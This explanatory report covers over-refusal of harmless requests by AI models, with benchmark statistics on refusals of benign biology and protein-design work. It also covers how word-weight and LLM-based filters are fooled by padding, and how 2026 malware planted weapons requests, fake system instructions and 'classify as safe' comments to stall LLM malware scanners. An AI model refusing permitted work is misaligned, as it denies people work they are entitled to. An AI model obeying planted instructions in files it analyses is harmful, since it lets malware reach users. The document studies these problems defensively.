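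A model can have a high refusal rate without recognising danger well. According to Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* results page, nine of the models refused at least 95% of a small set of clearly dangerous prompts, but the share of harmless tasks they refused ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting the share of harmless prompts it refused from the share of dangerous ones it refused. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use tasks (those with both beneficial and harmful uses).

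Also, 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals had the same reason code. The team takes this as a sign that the refusals come from the service around the model rather than from case-by-case reasoning, which agrees with SecureBio's findings about API-level blocks.

Kimi K2.6 refused 91% of the harmless protein-design tasks in RefusalBench but answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless questions. The benchmarks differ in their tasks and scoring, and either difference could affect the results. A model's over-refusal rate on one set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how often it will refuse different work.

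### Which professionals run into the filters

Biologists have the best-documented difficulties. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries to Claude Fable 5 when it released the model in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company expected many false positives and considered them acceptable if they helped avoid a possible catastrophe.

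When a user was blocked, a less capable model usually answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers every subject and counts correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Even at a 1% rate, the safeguards would trigger in 10,000 of every million sessions. If dangerous sessions were as rare as in the opening example, nearly all of those triggers would involve people with no harmful purpose.

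Complaints followed almost at once. In the Register article *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Claburn (2026) reported that customers were getting refusals to harmless questions, and that security researchers had complained of the same problem after earlier releases. AI researchers objected to a separate set of safeguards, which limited help with developing advanced language models and did not tell the user when they did so. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic apologised and agreed to make those safeguards visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

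In August, Anthropic revised the written rules behind its biology classifier, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The company expected the greatest improvement in everyday health and educational questions, such as what a laboratory result means. But Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use it for their research.

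Many of these remaining blocks aren't errors by Anthropic's definition. The company counts a false positive when a classifier reacts to content it isn't meant to cover, and it intends the classifier to cover dual-use research. If a vaccine researcher with no harmful purpose is blocked when she asks about growing a virus, Anthropic may therefore count the flag as correct, whereas the opening calculation counts it as a false positive because only dangerous requests deserve a flag. So a developer's published false-positive rate can fall while legitimate scientists still get the same refusals.

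The same caution applies to the figures for security work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let users search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. Anthropic also said that the new version's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, and that their wide safety margin would block some harmless uses. These may include a security analyst's examination of working attack code.

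Developers can reduce the burden on professionals by checking who they are. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. For people without such access, how much a block disrupts their work depends on the task. A student may hardly notice that a weaker model has answered. But Weidener and colleagues point out that when one model coordinates a series of protein-design steps, a refusal at any step stops the whole process. They cite an earlier study in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task.

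The evidence is less direct for historians and arms-control researchers. BioTIER's harmless prompts include some on general or widely known facts about biological weapons, which these researchers might well ask about, and most of the prompts that the strictest Claude models refused were on subjects close to risk. This suggests that a historian of Soviet biological weapons would meet more refusals than a historian of Soviet agriculture, but it doesn't show how many.

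OpenAI's 2026 models did much better on harmless biology. GPT-5.5 answered at least about 98% of BioTIER's harmless prompts. It was weaker on the hazardous prompts, refusing 67.2% of them in May and 52.3% in July. Those prompts include dual-use questions that are acceptable from verified researchers under the benchmark's rules, so some of the answers would have been appropriate for a specialist.

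### Dangerous requests that look like ordinary research

If 4 of the 10 dangerous requests in the opening example contained none of the words on a keyword filter's list, the filter could catch at most 6, no matter how few harmless requests it flagged. The real proportion of dangerous requests that lack listed words is hard to estimate, because operators mainly learn about the requests that their systems or investigators caught.

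In the BioTIER tests, Marshall and colleagues varied the tone and directness of the prompts so that a model couldn't do well just by refusing every question with a word such as "weaponization". In some prompts they disguised the kind of biological agent, which removed the names a keyword filter would look for. Only 10 of the 398 hazardous prompts led every model to refuse in at least seven of ten attempts.

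The missing words can't explain most of those failures. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused so few hazardous prompts that it must have answered many that had obvious warning signs. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one hazardous subject, which the researchers left unnamed for safety reasons. The same subject accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models answered. Their safeguards may not cover that subject, or its questions may resemble harmless ones too closely.

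In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models that included five worrying biology cases, which Tom's Hardware describes in *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*. Two involved grant applications, one for research on chikungunya virus and the other on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A third concerned how avian flu adapts to mammals. The other two involved toxins, with new medicines as the stated purpose.

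Anthropic relied heavily on information outside the requests to judge these cases. The chikungunya research raised some concern by itself, but Anthropic then found that the apparently civilian project would take place at a military facility. The request had come through a platform that disguised its origin by routing traffic through the United States. The orthopoxvirus application did not cause alarm at first, but Anthropic became suspicious because the account had a randomly generated email address, used a reseller and was linked to a group of banned accounts.

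These cases are poor examples of dangerous text without dangerous words. An application for orthopoxvirus research would normally name the viruses, so a keyword filter could have flagged it. The same filter would also have flagged an honest application to study smallpox vaccines, because the words indicate a sensitive subject, not whether the applicant is concealing something. One of the toxin cases comes closer, because the scientist told Claude to keep its descriptions vague. A filter that searched only for toxin names might have missed that work.

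The five cases also can't show how often dangerous requests get past a filter, because Anthropic chose them only from activity it had detected. It didn't establish that all five projects aimed at weapons. According to Tom's Hardware, the company acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmful biology from work on vaccines or on predicting how a virus spreads. Several of the users had evaded its regional restrictions, which gave it a reason to close their accounts whatever the research was for.

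The cases show why evidence from outside the text can be so useful. In the opening example, a flagged request had a probability of about 1 in 106 of being dangerous. Suppose investigators then find that the user has hidden their location, which is 50 times as common among dangerous users as among harmless users whose requests were flagged. The probability rises to about one in three. A second filter that searched for similar words would raise the probability much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

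## How does adding text change a filter's decision?

The invented classifier from the museum example starts at log-odds of −6. An ordinary program file with none of its weighted words stays at −6, so the classifier gives it a 0.0025 probability of being harmful. If someone adds a comment containing "nuclear", "weapon" and "warhead", whose weights are 2.5, 3 and 1.5, the log-odds rise by 7 to +1 and the probability rises to 0.73, although nothing else in the file has changed.

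Added words can also lower a score. The question about how to steal the museum's nuclear weapon had log-odds of −1.5, or a probability of 0.18, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would flag it. Adding four more words that each have a weight of −1, as "museum" does, lowers the log-odds to −5.5 and the probability to 0.004. The filter then lets the question pass, even though it still asks how to steal the weapon.

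The weights are invented, but padding (text added to a document to change its score) works the same way on any filter that adds up word weights. Moving the threshold makes one kind of padding harder and the other easier, so it doesn't solve the problem.

| Threshold | Reassuring words needed to get the question through | Weapons terms needed to get the file flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None, it already passes | 3 |
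| 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 1 |

A developer who lowers the threshold to catch padded requests therefore makes it easier for someone else to get a harmless file flagged.

### Good words in spam filtering

Two decades ago, spammers padded their messages with "good words", which are common in legitimate mail but rare in spam.

Graham's *Plan for Spam FAQ* describes a spam filter that judges a message by only the fifteen words that point most strongly towards spam or towards legitimate mail. Adding neutral words has no effect on this filter, but adding strongly innocent words can push incriminating ones out of the fifteen. For this reason, one of Graham's own articles about spam received the lowest possible spam probability, despite containing many words typical of spam. He thought spammers couldn't exploit the effect, because the most innocent words differ for each recipient (friends' nicknames,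 for example) and spammers can't find out what they are.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek estimated how many good words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters added up word weights. Naive Bayes, then the most popular method, calculates each word's weight separately, from how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, while maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together to fit the labels. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attribute partly to mistakes in the labels.

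| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common words from news articles | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| Words typical of ordinary English but not of spam (best list for each filter) | 112 | 149 |
| Words found with 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Words found with more than 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers had already used them so much. In the last two rows, the spammer used test messages to learn which words worked, which reduced the number of words needed far more for maximum entropy than for naive Bayes. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail doesn't guarantee that it resists padding. Maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it relied heavily on a few words. Its strongest indicator of legitimate mail, a single word, supplied 63% of the change needed to get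 a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

The results don't refute Graham's argument, which was about filters trained on one person's mail. Lowd and Meek trained their filters for all users together, because each volunteer had labelled too few messages to train a personal filter.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. In one experiment, the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less spam when the messages were padded. After they retrained it with padded messages labelled as spam, it blocked about as much as before the attack. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, found that good words in new messages could even help the filters recognise spam, once 30 good words had been added to half of the training spam. They warn that this works only while spammers keep using the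 same words.

If developers retrain a weapons filter with added harmless files that are padded with weapons terms, the weights of those terms fall. Real weapons requests that contain the terms then score lower, so the filter is more likely to miss them.

Attackers can also influence the weights of a filter that retrains on incoming mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which researchers added common words to the training spam. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other, because the filter now associated ordinary words with spam. Blaine Nelson and co-authors later reported that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make a spam filter unusable.

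Malware scanners based on machine learning can have a similar weakness. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) describes an antivirus product that classified most known malicious files as harmless after researchers appended extra strings to them.

### Sums, averages, maxima and openings

The effect of padding on a score depends on how the filter combines evidence. The museum classifier counts each word once, however often it occurs. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) contrasts spam filters that work this way with POPFile, which counts every repetition. If the museum classifier counted repetitions, a text that used "nuclear" four times and no other weighted word would have its log-odds rise from −3.5 to +4 and its probability from 0.03 to 0.98. A long article on nuclear medicine could reach that score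 without any padding.

A filter can also divide a document into passages, score each one and combine the scores. Suppose a harmless manual has 19 passages that each score 0.01, and someone adds a weapons passage that scores 0.90. The average is about 0.05, so a filter that uses the average with a threshold of 0.1 passes the manual, while one that uses the highest score with the same threshold flags it.

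Suppose someone hides a dangerous request that scores 0.90 among 19 harmless passages that each score 0.01. This document has the same twenty scores as the manual, so the filter that averages scores misses the request and the filter that takes the maximum catches it. No formula that uses only these scores can pass the manual and flag the request. To do both, a filter has to score the added weapons passage lower than the real request, which requires distinguishing the two by more than their subject.

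Some filters save time by reading only the opening of a document. Nothing after the cut-off, whether padding or harmful text, affects their decision.

| How the filter scores a document | Effect of reassuring or irrelevant text | Effect of alarming text |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up word weights | Reassuring words lower the score; irrelevant words do nothing | Every new alarming word raises the score |
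| Averages over passages | Even irrelevant text lowers a high score | A short addition to a long document has little effect |
| Takes the highest-scoring passage | No effect | One passage can be enough for a flag |
| Reads only the opening | No effect after the cut-off | No effect after the cut-off |

When a filter averages scores across the whole text, a long document's score changes little after a short alarming addition, but a short document's score can change a lot because the added passage may make up half the text.

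Jorgensen and colleagues tested a version of the maximum rule on e-mail. Their filter divided each message into parts and classified the message as spam if any part looked like spam. The most successful version divided the words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail, and neutral ones. Words typical of legitimate mail were therefore in a different group from the spam words and couldn't offset them.

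The researchers added 500 good words to half of the spam messages. Their filter's catch rate for all spam fell from 96.3% to 92.7%, while the rate for an ordinary filter that added up weights fell from 98.6% to 56.7%. Since half of the spam was unpadded, the ordinary filter probably missed most of the padded messages.

Jorgensen and colleagues also tried discarding the reassuring and neutral words. Adding reassuring words to a message then had no effect, but the filter caught at most 75.7% of the spam because it had lost evidence that helped it recognise legitimate mail. A weapons filter that counted only alarming words would probably have the same drawback, and adding alarming words would still raise its scores.

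Another filter in their study read only the first 2,500 bytes of each message by default, which reduced the effect of good words only when they were added at the end. With 500 added words, the filter caught 70.2% of spam when the researchers let it read 5,000 bytes and 62.7% when they let it read 10,000.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found the same trade-off in much longer texts in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They tested whether probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal states as it processes a prompt, could detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For the long tests, they combined harmful or harmless requests with large amounts of code from GitHub. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

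| How the probe combines its scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 9.51% | 0% | 82.14% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The averaging probe missed almost every long attack because a few harmful sentences hardly affect an average over so much code. The probe that took the highest scores wrongly flagged long harmless prompts, because every extra token is another chance for a mistake. If each passage of a harmless text has a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold, and the mistakes are independent, a text of 1,000 passages has a 63% chance of a false positive. The error rates also depend on the details of the probe. A similar probe that used the maximum score flagged only 7.76% of the long harmless prompts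 and missed 0.4% of the long attacks.

The probe in the last row combines the two methods. It averages over ten tokens at a time, so one odd token is less likely to trigger it, and then takes the highest average, so the surrounding code can't dilute an attack. Kramár and colleagues trained this probe only on short prompts. A probe that used a weighted average did about as well on long prompts, but only after training on them, which cost 22 times as much.

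The researchers filled the long harmless prompts with ordinary code, so the low rate of false positives on them doesn't show that the combined method resists padding that resembles a request for an attack. If someone planted such text in harmless code, the probe might well give it the same score as a real request.

### Keyword protests against surveillance

Internet users have also added alarming words to harmless messages, hoping to cause false positives in the e-mail monitoring they believed intelligence agencies, especially the US National Security Agency (NSA), were doing.

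The text editor Emacs has a command called "spook", which inserts 15 phrases by default into an outgoing message to make it more attractive to "automated keyword scanners", according to its program file, the Free Software Foundation's *spook.el* (1987). In GNU's *Mail Amusements*, a page of the Emacs manual, the idea is that if enough people add suspicious words, the agencies reading the messages will have so much spurious material that they give up. The manual claims only that this amuses some people, not that it works.

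Activists tried to organise the same thing on a large scale with Jam Echelon Day on 21 October 1999. Echelon was a surveillance network that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were believed to operate. The activists' appeal, which appeared on the Information Security News mailing list, asked people to send at least one e-mail containing at least 50 keywords. The organisers said coherent sentences were unnecessary because Echelon's computers looked only for certain words.

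The public could not check that claim. Balint (1999) reported in *Spy in the sky?* that the NSA would neither confirm nor deny that Echelon existed, and that the effect of the protest would probably never become public. Tech Monitor quoted one critic of the surveillance, Duncan Campbell, who had documented Echelon for the European Parliament, as saying that the protest would not affect Echelon's operations.

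In 2013 the artist Ben Grosser released a browser extension that automated the method. It added a computer-generated story full of likely search terms to every new Gmail message (Grosser 2013, *ScareMail*). The NSA had not released a list of its keywords, so he used one that the US Department of Homeland Security had compiled for searching social media. The list included "Al Qaeda" but also everyday words such as "plot" and "facility". The extension generated a different story each time to make it harder for the NSA to filter out the added text. Nextgov's *How to Get NSA's Attention (It's Art)* (2013) described the plan as counterintuitive, since Grosser was trying to attract surveillance to e-mails about his new cat in order to show that "words do not equal intent".

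The filter in the earlier base-rate example raised 9.5 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones per million requests. If it checked a million e-mails, and protesters added enough keywords to 1% of them to trigger it, it would raise about 10,000 more false flags. The share of correct flags would fall from 0.9% to less than 0.1%. One e-mail in a hundred is a great many for a protest, however, and an agency could respond by giving the protesters' favourite words less weight. It would then miss some dangerous messages that it could have recognised only by those words. The protesters also didn't know whether the agencies relied on keywords alone. An agency that also considered who was writing to whom could discard most of the extra flags.

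The protesters needed many participants because a few extra false positives would hardly have affected the NSA. But the malware authors of 2026 need only one false positive on their own file, if it stops the model from examining the file.

### What language models change

Padding can only move a number when a filter adds up weights, but it can affect a language model in other ways as well.

Added text can still change a score or a verdict. Kramár and colleagues had ordinary Gemini models classify the same test prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model, missed 11.37% of the short attacks and 55.41% of the long ones, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% and 6.06%. The long and short tests used different requests, which could explain small differences between them but hardly a fivefold increase. Irrelevant text can therefore hide an attack from one language model and have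 little effect on another. Zhang's team found that a single irrelevant word related to harm made eight models refuse more often.

Added text can also act as an instruction, as in prompt injection. In a filter that adds up word weights, a sentence asking for a file to be reported as safe affects the score only through the weights of its words, and the rest of a long file can outweigh them. If the filter is a language model and it follows the instruction, the verdict may be the same however much evidence the rest of the file contains.

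Finally, added text can stop a scanner from finishing its analysis. A conventional malware classifier might give a comment about nuclear weapons zero weight, since the subject has little to do with whether a program steals passwords, and the malicious code would still count in full. In an LLM scanner, the same comment can trigger the safety filter and stop the model before it judges the malicious code.

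## How has weapons text been used to stop malware scanners?

Security researchers described two attempts to stop malware scanners with weapons text in 2026. In June, they found requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons at the top of a malicious file in a series of Python packages. At the end of August, ESET announced that a Russia-aligned group had put a shorter request, about nuclear weapons only, in a script. The researchers explained what they thought the attackers intended, but did not name any security product that the text had misled.

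### The Hades packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download from public registries such as the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python and npm for JavaScript. In September 2025, attackers began infecting npm packages with Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself). It stole developers' login credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages.

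A variant called Hades reached PyPI in June 2026. *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, a report by Socket, a company that looks for malicious packages, counts 60 infected versions of 37 PyPI packages. Socket announced 37 of those versions on 7 June and the other 23 the next day. It counted 471 infected package versions when it included related attacks on npm, while SC Media reported 473 since 1 June. These figures don't show how many computers the worm infected.

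Six of the packages that Socket added on the Monday were established bioinformatics tools. Researchers use them for machine learning on networks of data and for patient phenotyping (describing patients' traits in a form computers can compare). Other packages had names that suggested AI tools or misspelt a popular package's name, such as "rsquests" for "requests". Raj (2026), in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, points out that genomics and machine-learning researchers have access to cloud systems, clinical data and shared computing clusters. Credentials from one researcher's laptop could therefore let the attackers into much larger systems.

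The malicious code ran when the victim started Python or, in the bioinformatics packages, when a program loaded the package. It used Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to start the payload, a file of about 5.4 megabytes containing the part of the malware that does the damage. The payload collected access tokens for GitHub and several package registries, keys for cloud services, SSH keys (which give access to other computers), command histories and the settings of AI coding tools. Raj also found that it searched password managers. The payload encrypted this data and uploaded it to GitHub. It could then use the stolen credentials to publish more infected packages, and copy itself to other computers that the victim could log in to.

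The first 99 lines of the payload file were a comment, and the malicious code was on line 101. According to Raj, the comment imitated a classified briefing, claimed that the model's safety rules no longer applied, and asked for instructions for making biological weapons and a nuclear device. It therefore combined prompt injection with text that triggers refusals.

The Hacker News (2026), citing the security company StepSecurity, describes a different planted text, an instruction to classify the malicious package as safe. The weapons requests were instead meant to make the model refuse. Zscaler also describes the instruction, and places it at the top of a file with the same name as Raj's. The Hacker News lists some of the same package versions that Raj examined. The attackers may have used more than one text, or the analysts may have emphasised different parts of the same one.

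Nobody has established who wrote the comment. Raj attributes the packages to TeamPCP, the group that Zscaler links to earlier versions of the worm. But TeamPCP published the worm's source code on 12 May, so anyone could have adapted it, and Zscaler is less sure who carried out later attacks. GitLab's *Une campagne imitant Shai-Hulud cible les développeurs Python via le typosquatting PyPI* (2026) attributes the attack to a copycat. Attackers were still reusing the worm in November, when *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem That Steals Credentials* (Pandya, 2026) described a version in a package for the Ruby programming language.

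### GuardBreaker

Hades could infect anyone who installed one of the packages, while the script that ESET examined came from an attack on a single target in Ukraine. ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker and attributes the script to the group UAC-0099.

Zahorulko's *UAC-0099 Attack Detection* reports that the group has conducted cyber-espionage against Ukraine since mid-2022, with targets including government authorities, the armed forces and defence companies. ESET's researchers say it typically attacks the transport and energy sectors. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* adds that the group has broken into networks and handed suitable targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

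The script was written in VBScript, a Windows scripting language, and was meant to download and install MATCHBOIL, a loader that brings further malware onto a computer. Only UAC-0099 uses MATCHBOIL, which is good evidence that the script belonged to the group. In July, Ukraine's computer emergency response team had warned that the group was distributing a new version of the loader disguised as a plugin for the text editor Notepad++, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026).

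The planted comment was much simpler than the one in Hades. It was a request for help making a nuclear weapon, and ESET doesn't mention any fake system instructions. Descriptions of the Hades comment had been public since June, so UAC-0099 could have copied the idea, but ESET doesn't claim it did.

ESET infers from the comment that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to include an AI system. In other recent attacks, the group's malware checked whether the computer was running IDA, which analysts use to disassemble programs, or Wireshark, which records network traffic. A group that already tries to avoid human analysts might well try to avoid automated ones. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so the group could have included it without knowing whether this target used an LLM scanner.

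### From the comment to the missing verdict

Socket says the Hades comment could affect a weakly built scanner in four ways: it could trigger a refusal, confuse the scanner about its prompt, pollute its context or make it classify the file prematurely. These effects would occur at different points between when the attacker adds the comment and when the scanner lets the file through.

| Step | What the attackers want to happen | Effect named by Socket |
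|---|---|---|
| The attackers add the comment | The interpreter, the program that runs the script, skips it, so the malware still works | None |
| The scanner sends the file to a model | The comment takes up space that the code could have used | Polluted context |
| The model processes the file | It mistakes the planted text for instructions or a request from the analyst | Prompt confusion |
| A safety filter reacts | It stops the analysis because of the weapons text | Refusal |
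| The model's reply reaches the scanner | It contains no verdict, or one that the model reached before examining the code | Premature classification |
| The surrounding software decides what to do | It treats the missing verdict as clearance | None |

A classifier that checks the input may block the file before the main model processes any of it, in which case the file can't confuse the model.

A language model's context is all the text it can consider at once. At roughly four characters per token, the Hades payload would take up about 1.3 million tokens, which is too much for many models. A scanner's developer might therefore send the model only the beginning of each file. If the scanner cut the file off within the first 99 lines, the model would receive the comment and none of the malicious code. ESET describes a cruder attempt to exploit the same limit, in which an npm package repeated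 a stock phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. The GuardBreaker comment was too short to fill much of the context, so it would have to work in some other way.

Xakep's *Хакеры внедряют в малварь промпты о ядерном оружии* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine, explains GuardBreaker as a case of prompt confusion. If the scanner doesn't mark the file as untrusted, the model may treat the comment as a request and refuse it. The fake system instructions in Hades could cause a different confusion, because they resemble instructions from the scanner's operator.

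A refusal leaves the scanner without a verdict, while premature classification produces an unreliable one. Socket doesn't say which verdict it expects. A model might classify the file as harmless because the opening suggests that it contains only strange text. It might also classify the file as dangerous because of the weapons requests. That verdict would be correct, but for the wrong reason, since the attackers' comment would have triggered it rather than the malware itself.

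Attackers can't control the last step and don't know whether a scanner will fail open or fail closed, but they lose little by trying. If the scanner fails closed, it may only block a file that it would have detected as malware anyway. On a computer without an LLM scanner, the comment has no effect.

### Did either attempt succeed?

The most direct evidence about Hades comes from a trial in June. According to Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, a user of the social network X asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to scan the file and received a "Chat paused" message. The message suggests that a safety filter stopped the scan, as the attackers presumably intended. Tom's Hardware calls the trial "by no means scientific".

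It's not clear whether the weapons text caused the pause. Anthropic's classifiers also react to malware, so the payload could have triggered one without the comment. To separate the two causes, the user would have needed to submit the same file without the comment, and Tom's Hardware doesn't mention such a test. The timing also matters, because in June a comment about biological weapons was very likely to trigger Fable 5's strict launch safeguards, which Anthropic loosened in August. Other companies' models had different safeguards.

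Even if the comment did cause the pause, the user had not bypassed a security product. He could see that the chat had stopped and knew he had no verdict. For a malicious package to get through, a scanner would have had to receive the same refusal and then clear the file, and every other check would have had to miss it. Tom's Hardware also describes a hypothetical developer who asks whether a package contains malware and gets a reassuring answer. A paused chat is no evidence that a model would give such a false-clean verdict.

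There is even less evidence about GuardBreaker. ESET describes what the comment was meant to do, and BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) states that public reports identify no model or product that it bypassed. RBC-Ukraine's *Российские хакеры "ломают" ИИ-защиту* cites ESET but reports as fact that the technique makes models refuse to check files and leaves the malware undetected. Xakep presents a refusal or a wrong classification only as the worst case.

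Zscaler's analysts found an instruction in the Hades payload to give a false-clean verdict. Their analysis lists the verdict itself as "observed", but they don't report a scanner that followed the instruction.

The Hades malware stole data, but the thefts don't show that the comment fooled a scanner. Raj reports that stolen data began to arrive in the attackers' GitHub account about 20 minutes after they published the six bioinformatics packages, and that the account created 30 repositories in three and a half hours. But developers can install a package without scanning it, and some of the data may have been stolen by other Hades packages, which had been available since the weekend.

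Earlier versions of the worm also spread widely without any such text. Zscaler's comparison of the attacks from September 2025 onwards shows no attempt to evade LLM scanners before the Hades packages. By 5 June, researchers had found more than 300 malicious package versions from Miasma, an earlier branch of the worm, according to SecurityWeek. The number of infected packages is therefore a poor measure of whether the comment worked.

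The planted text may have worked without anyone reporting it. When a scanner lets a file through after its model refuses to analyze it, the operator may not notice the refusal, and a company that does discover one has little reason to publish it. A log showing that a scanner received a refusal for one of these files and then cleared it would be convincing evidence. Researchers can also test models and scanners directly, which gives much better evidence than waiting for victims to come forward.

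### How researchers caught the packages

Socket says the Hades comment is "not a magical bypass against static detection", meaning detection that examines a file without running it. Analysts can still search for known pieces of malicious code, or measure how random the data looks, since encrypted code looks more random than ordinary code. They can also convert the program into a diagram of its structure, which normally leaves out the comments. Socket adds that rules for detecting suspicious behaviour still work. None of these methods involves a safety filter that could trigger a refusal.

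GitLab's researchers confirmed this by decrypting the payload through static analysis, without running any of its code. They had flagged five malicious packages on 7 June, including one that imitated the widely used NumPy. The attackers first published harmless versions of some of the packages and added the worm only after those versions had appeared on PyPI without trouble.

The attackers published the six bioinformatics packages at 03:09 and 03:10 UTC on 8 June. Endor Labs, the security company for which Raj wrote his analysis, reported them to PyPI, which quarantined the first after about three minutes and the last after about 23. Stolen data began to arrive before PyPI had quarantined the last package.

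Raj points to several warning signs outside the file's text. The attackers uploaded the packages with Bun instead of a normal Python publishing tool, released all six in under a minute, and used version numbers that did not appear in the projects' GitHub repositories. Planted text can't hide these signs, because an automated check can find them without opening the file. In a related attack on an AI programming tool, a code formatter stopped another variant of the worm. The Hacker News reports that the attackers tried twice to get their file accepted, but it broke the project's formatting rules both times.

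It is harder to tell how AI-based scanners handled Hades. Socket published its AI scanner's correct analysis of an infected package called langchain-core-mcp, but that package contained only the code that searched for the payload and started it. The payload was missing, along with the weapons text in its opening comment, so the result doesn't show how the scanner would respond to that text.

Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, credits Socket's AI malware detection system with finding the original 37 infected versions. If that is right, at least one AI-based system detected the attack despite the comment. But it is unclear from the summary whether the system gave the payload file to a language model or recognised the packages from other signs, such as the startup file that launched the malware.

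## How well does planted text work when tested?

A single paused chat couldn't show whether the weapons text in the Hades file had any effect. To test planted text, researchers can give a model the same file with and without the text and count how often the outcome changes. Most of their tests have used text claiming that a file is harmless, which is meant to make the model judge a malicious file clean. Tests of weapons text are rarer and much smaller.

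### Text from real malware

Fetterman's survey for Cisco Talos covers 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026, all containing text meant to influence an AI system's analysis. They belong to four families of related malware, which Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. In Talos' tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Fetterman concludes that planted text takes little effort to add but works inconsistently.

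The 35% is for the best techniques, so the average across all techniques would be lower. It counts outcomes that favoured the attacker, not just refusals, and a false-clean verdict favours the attacker at least as much as a refusal does.

Whether repeating a scan helps depends on how the 35% average arises. If each scan independently had a 35% chance of going wrong, three scans of the same file would all go wrong only about 4% of the time. But if the planted text nearly always misled some models and never misled others, repeating the scan with a vulnerable model would hardly help.

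FRUITSHELL, the earliest of the four, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment describing it as only a prime number generator, but it contains no code to generate primes. In the 15 months after somebody submitted the script to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners, Talos found the same comment word for word in nine other scripts from at least four attackers. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one text of this kind to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks. That text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed criminal use.

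The copying is only weak evidence that the comment works, because it is so cheap to include.

Talos finds such samples with CAIRN, an open-source tool that searches information extracted from files, so Talos doesn't have to download or run the malware. According to Help Net Security, CAIRN looks for traces such as embedded prompts, the addresses of AI services and text written to fool an AI scanner. It first confirms that a sample contains AI-related text, then looks for combinations suggesting that the text has a purpose, and reserves a third level for confirmed malware families.

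Fetterman argues that planted text is always detectable because it has to be in plain text. An exact search will find a copied comment like FRUITSHELL's, but new wording is harder to find because the search has to identify the text's purpose. The 84 samples can't show how common planted text is, because they don't include any that the searches missed.

### Claims that a script is harmless

In March 2026, the internet company Cloudflare found scripts on its servers with thousands of lines of repeated comments telling AI reviewers, in several languages, that the code was legitimate. Its researchers then added similar comments to 100 scripts already confirmed as malicious or abusive, and reported the results in *Adversarial deception* (2026). Just over half of the scripts were for phishing, and about a third disguised the origin of internet traffic.

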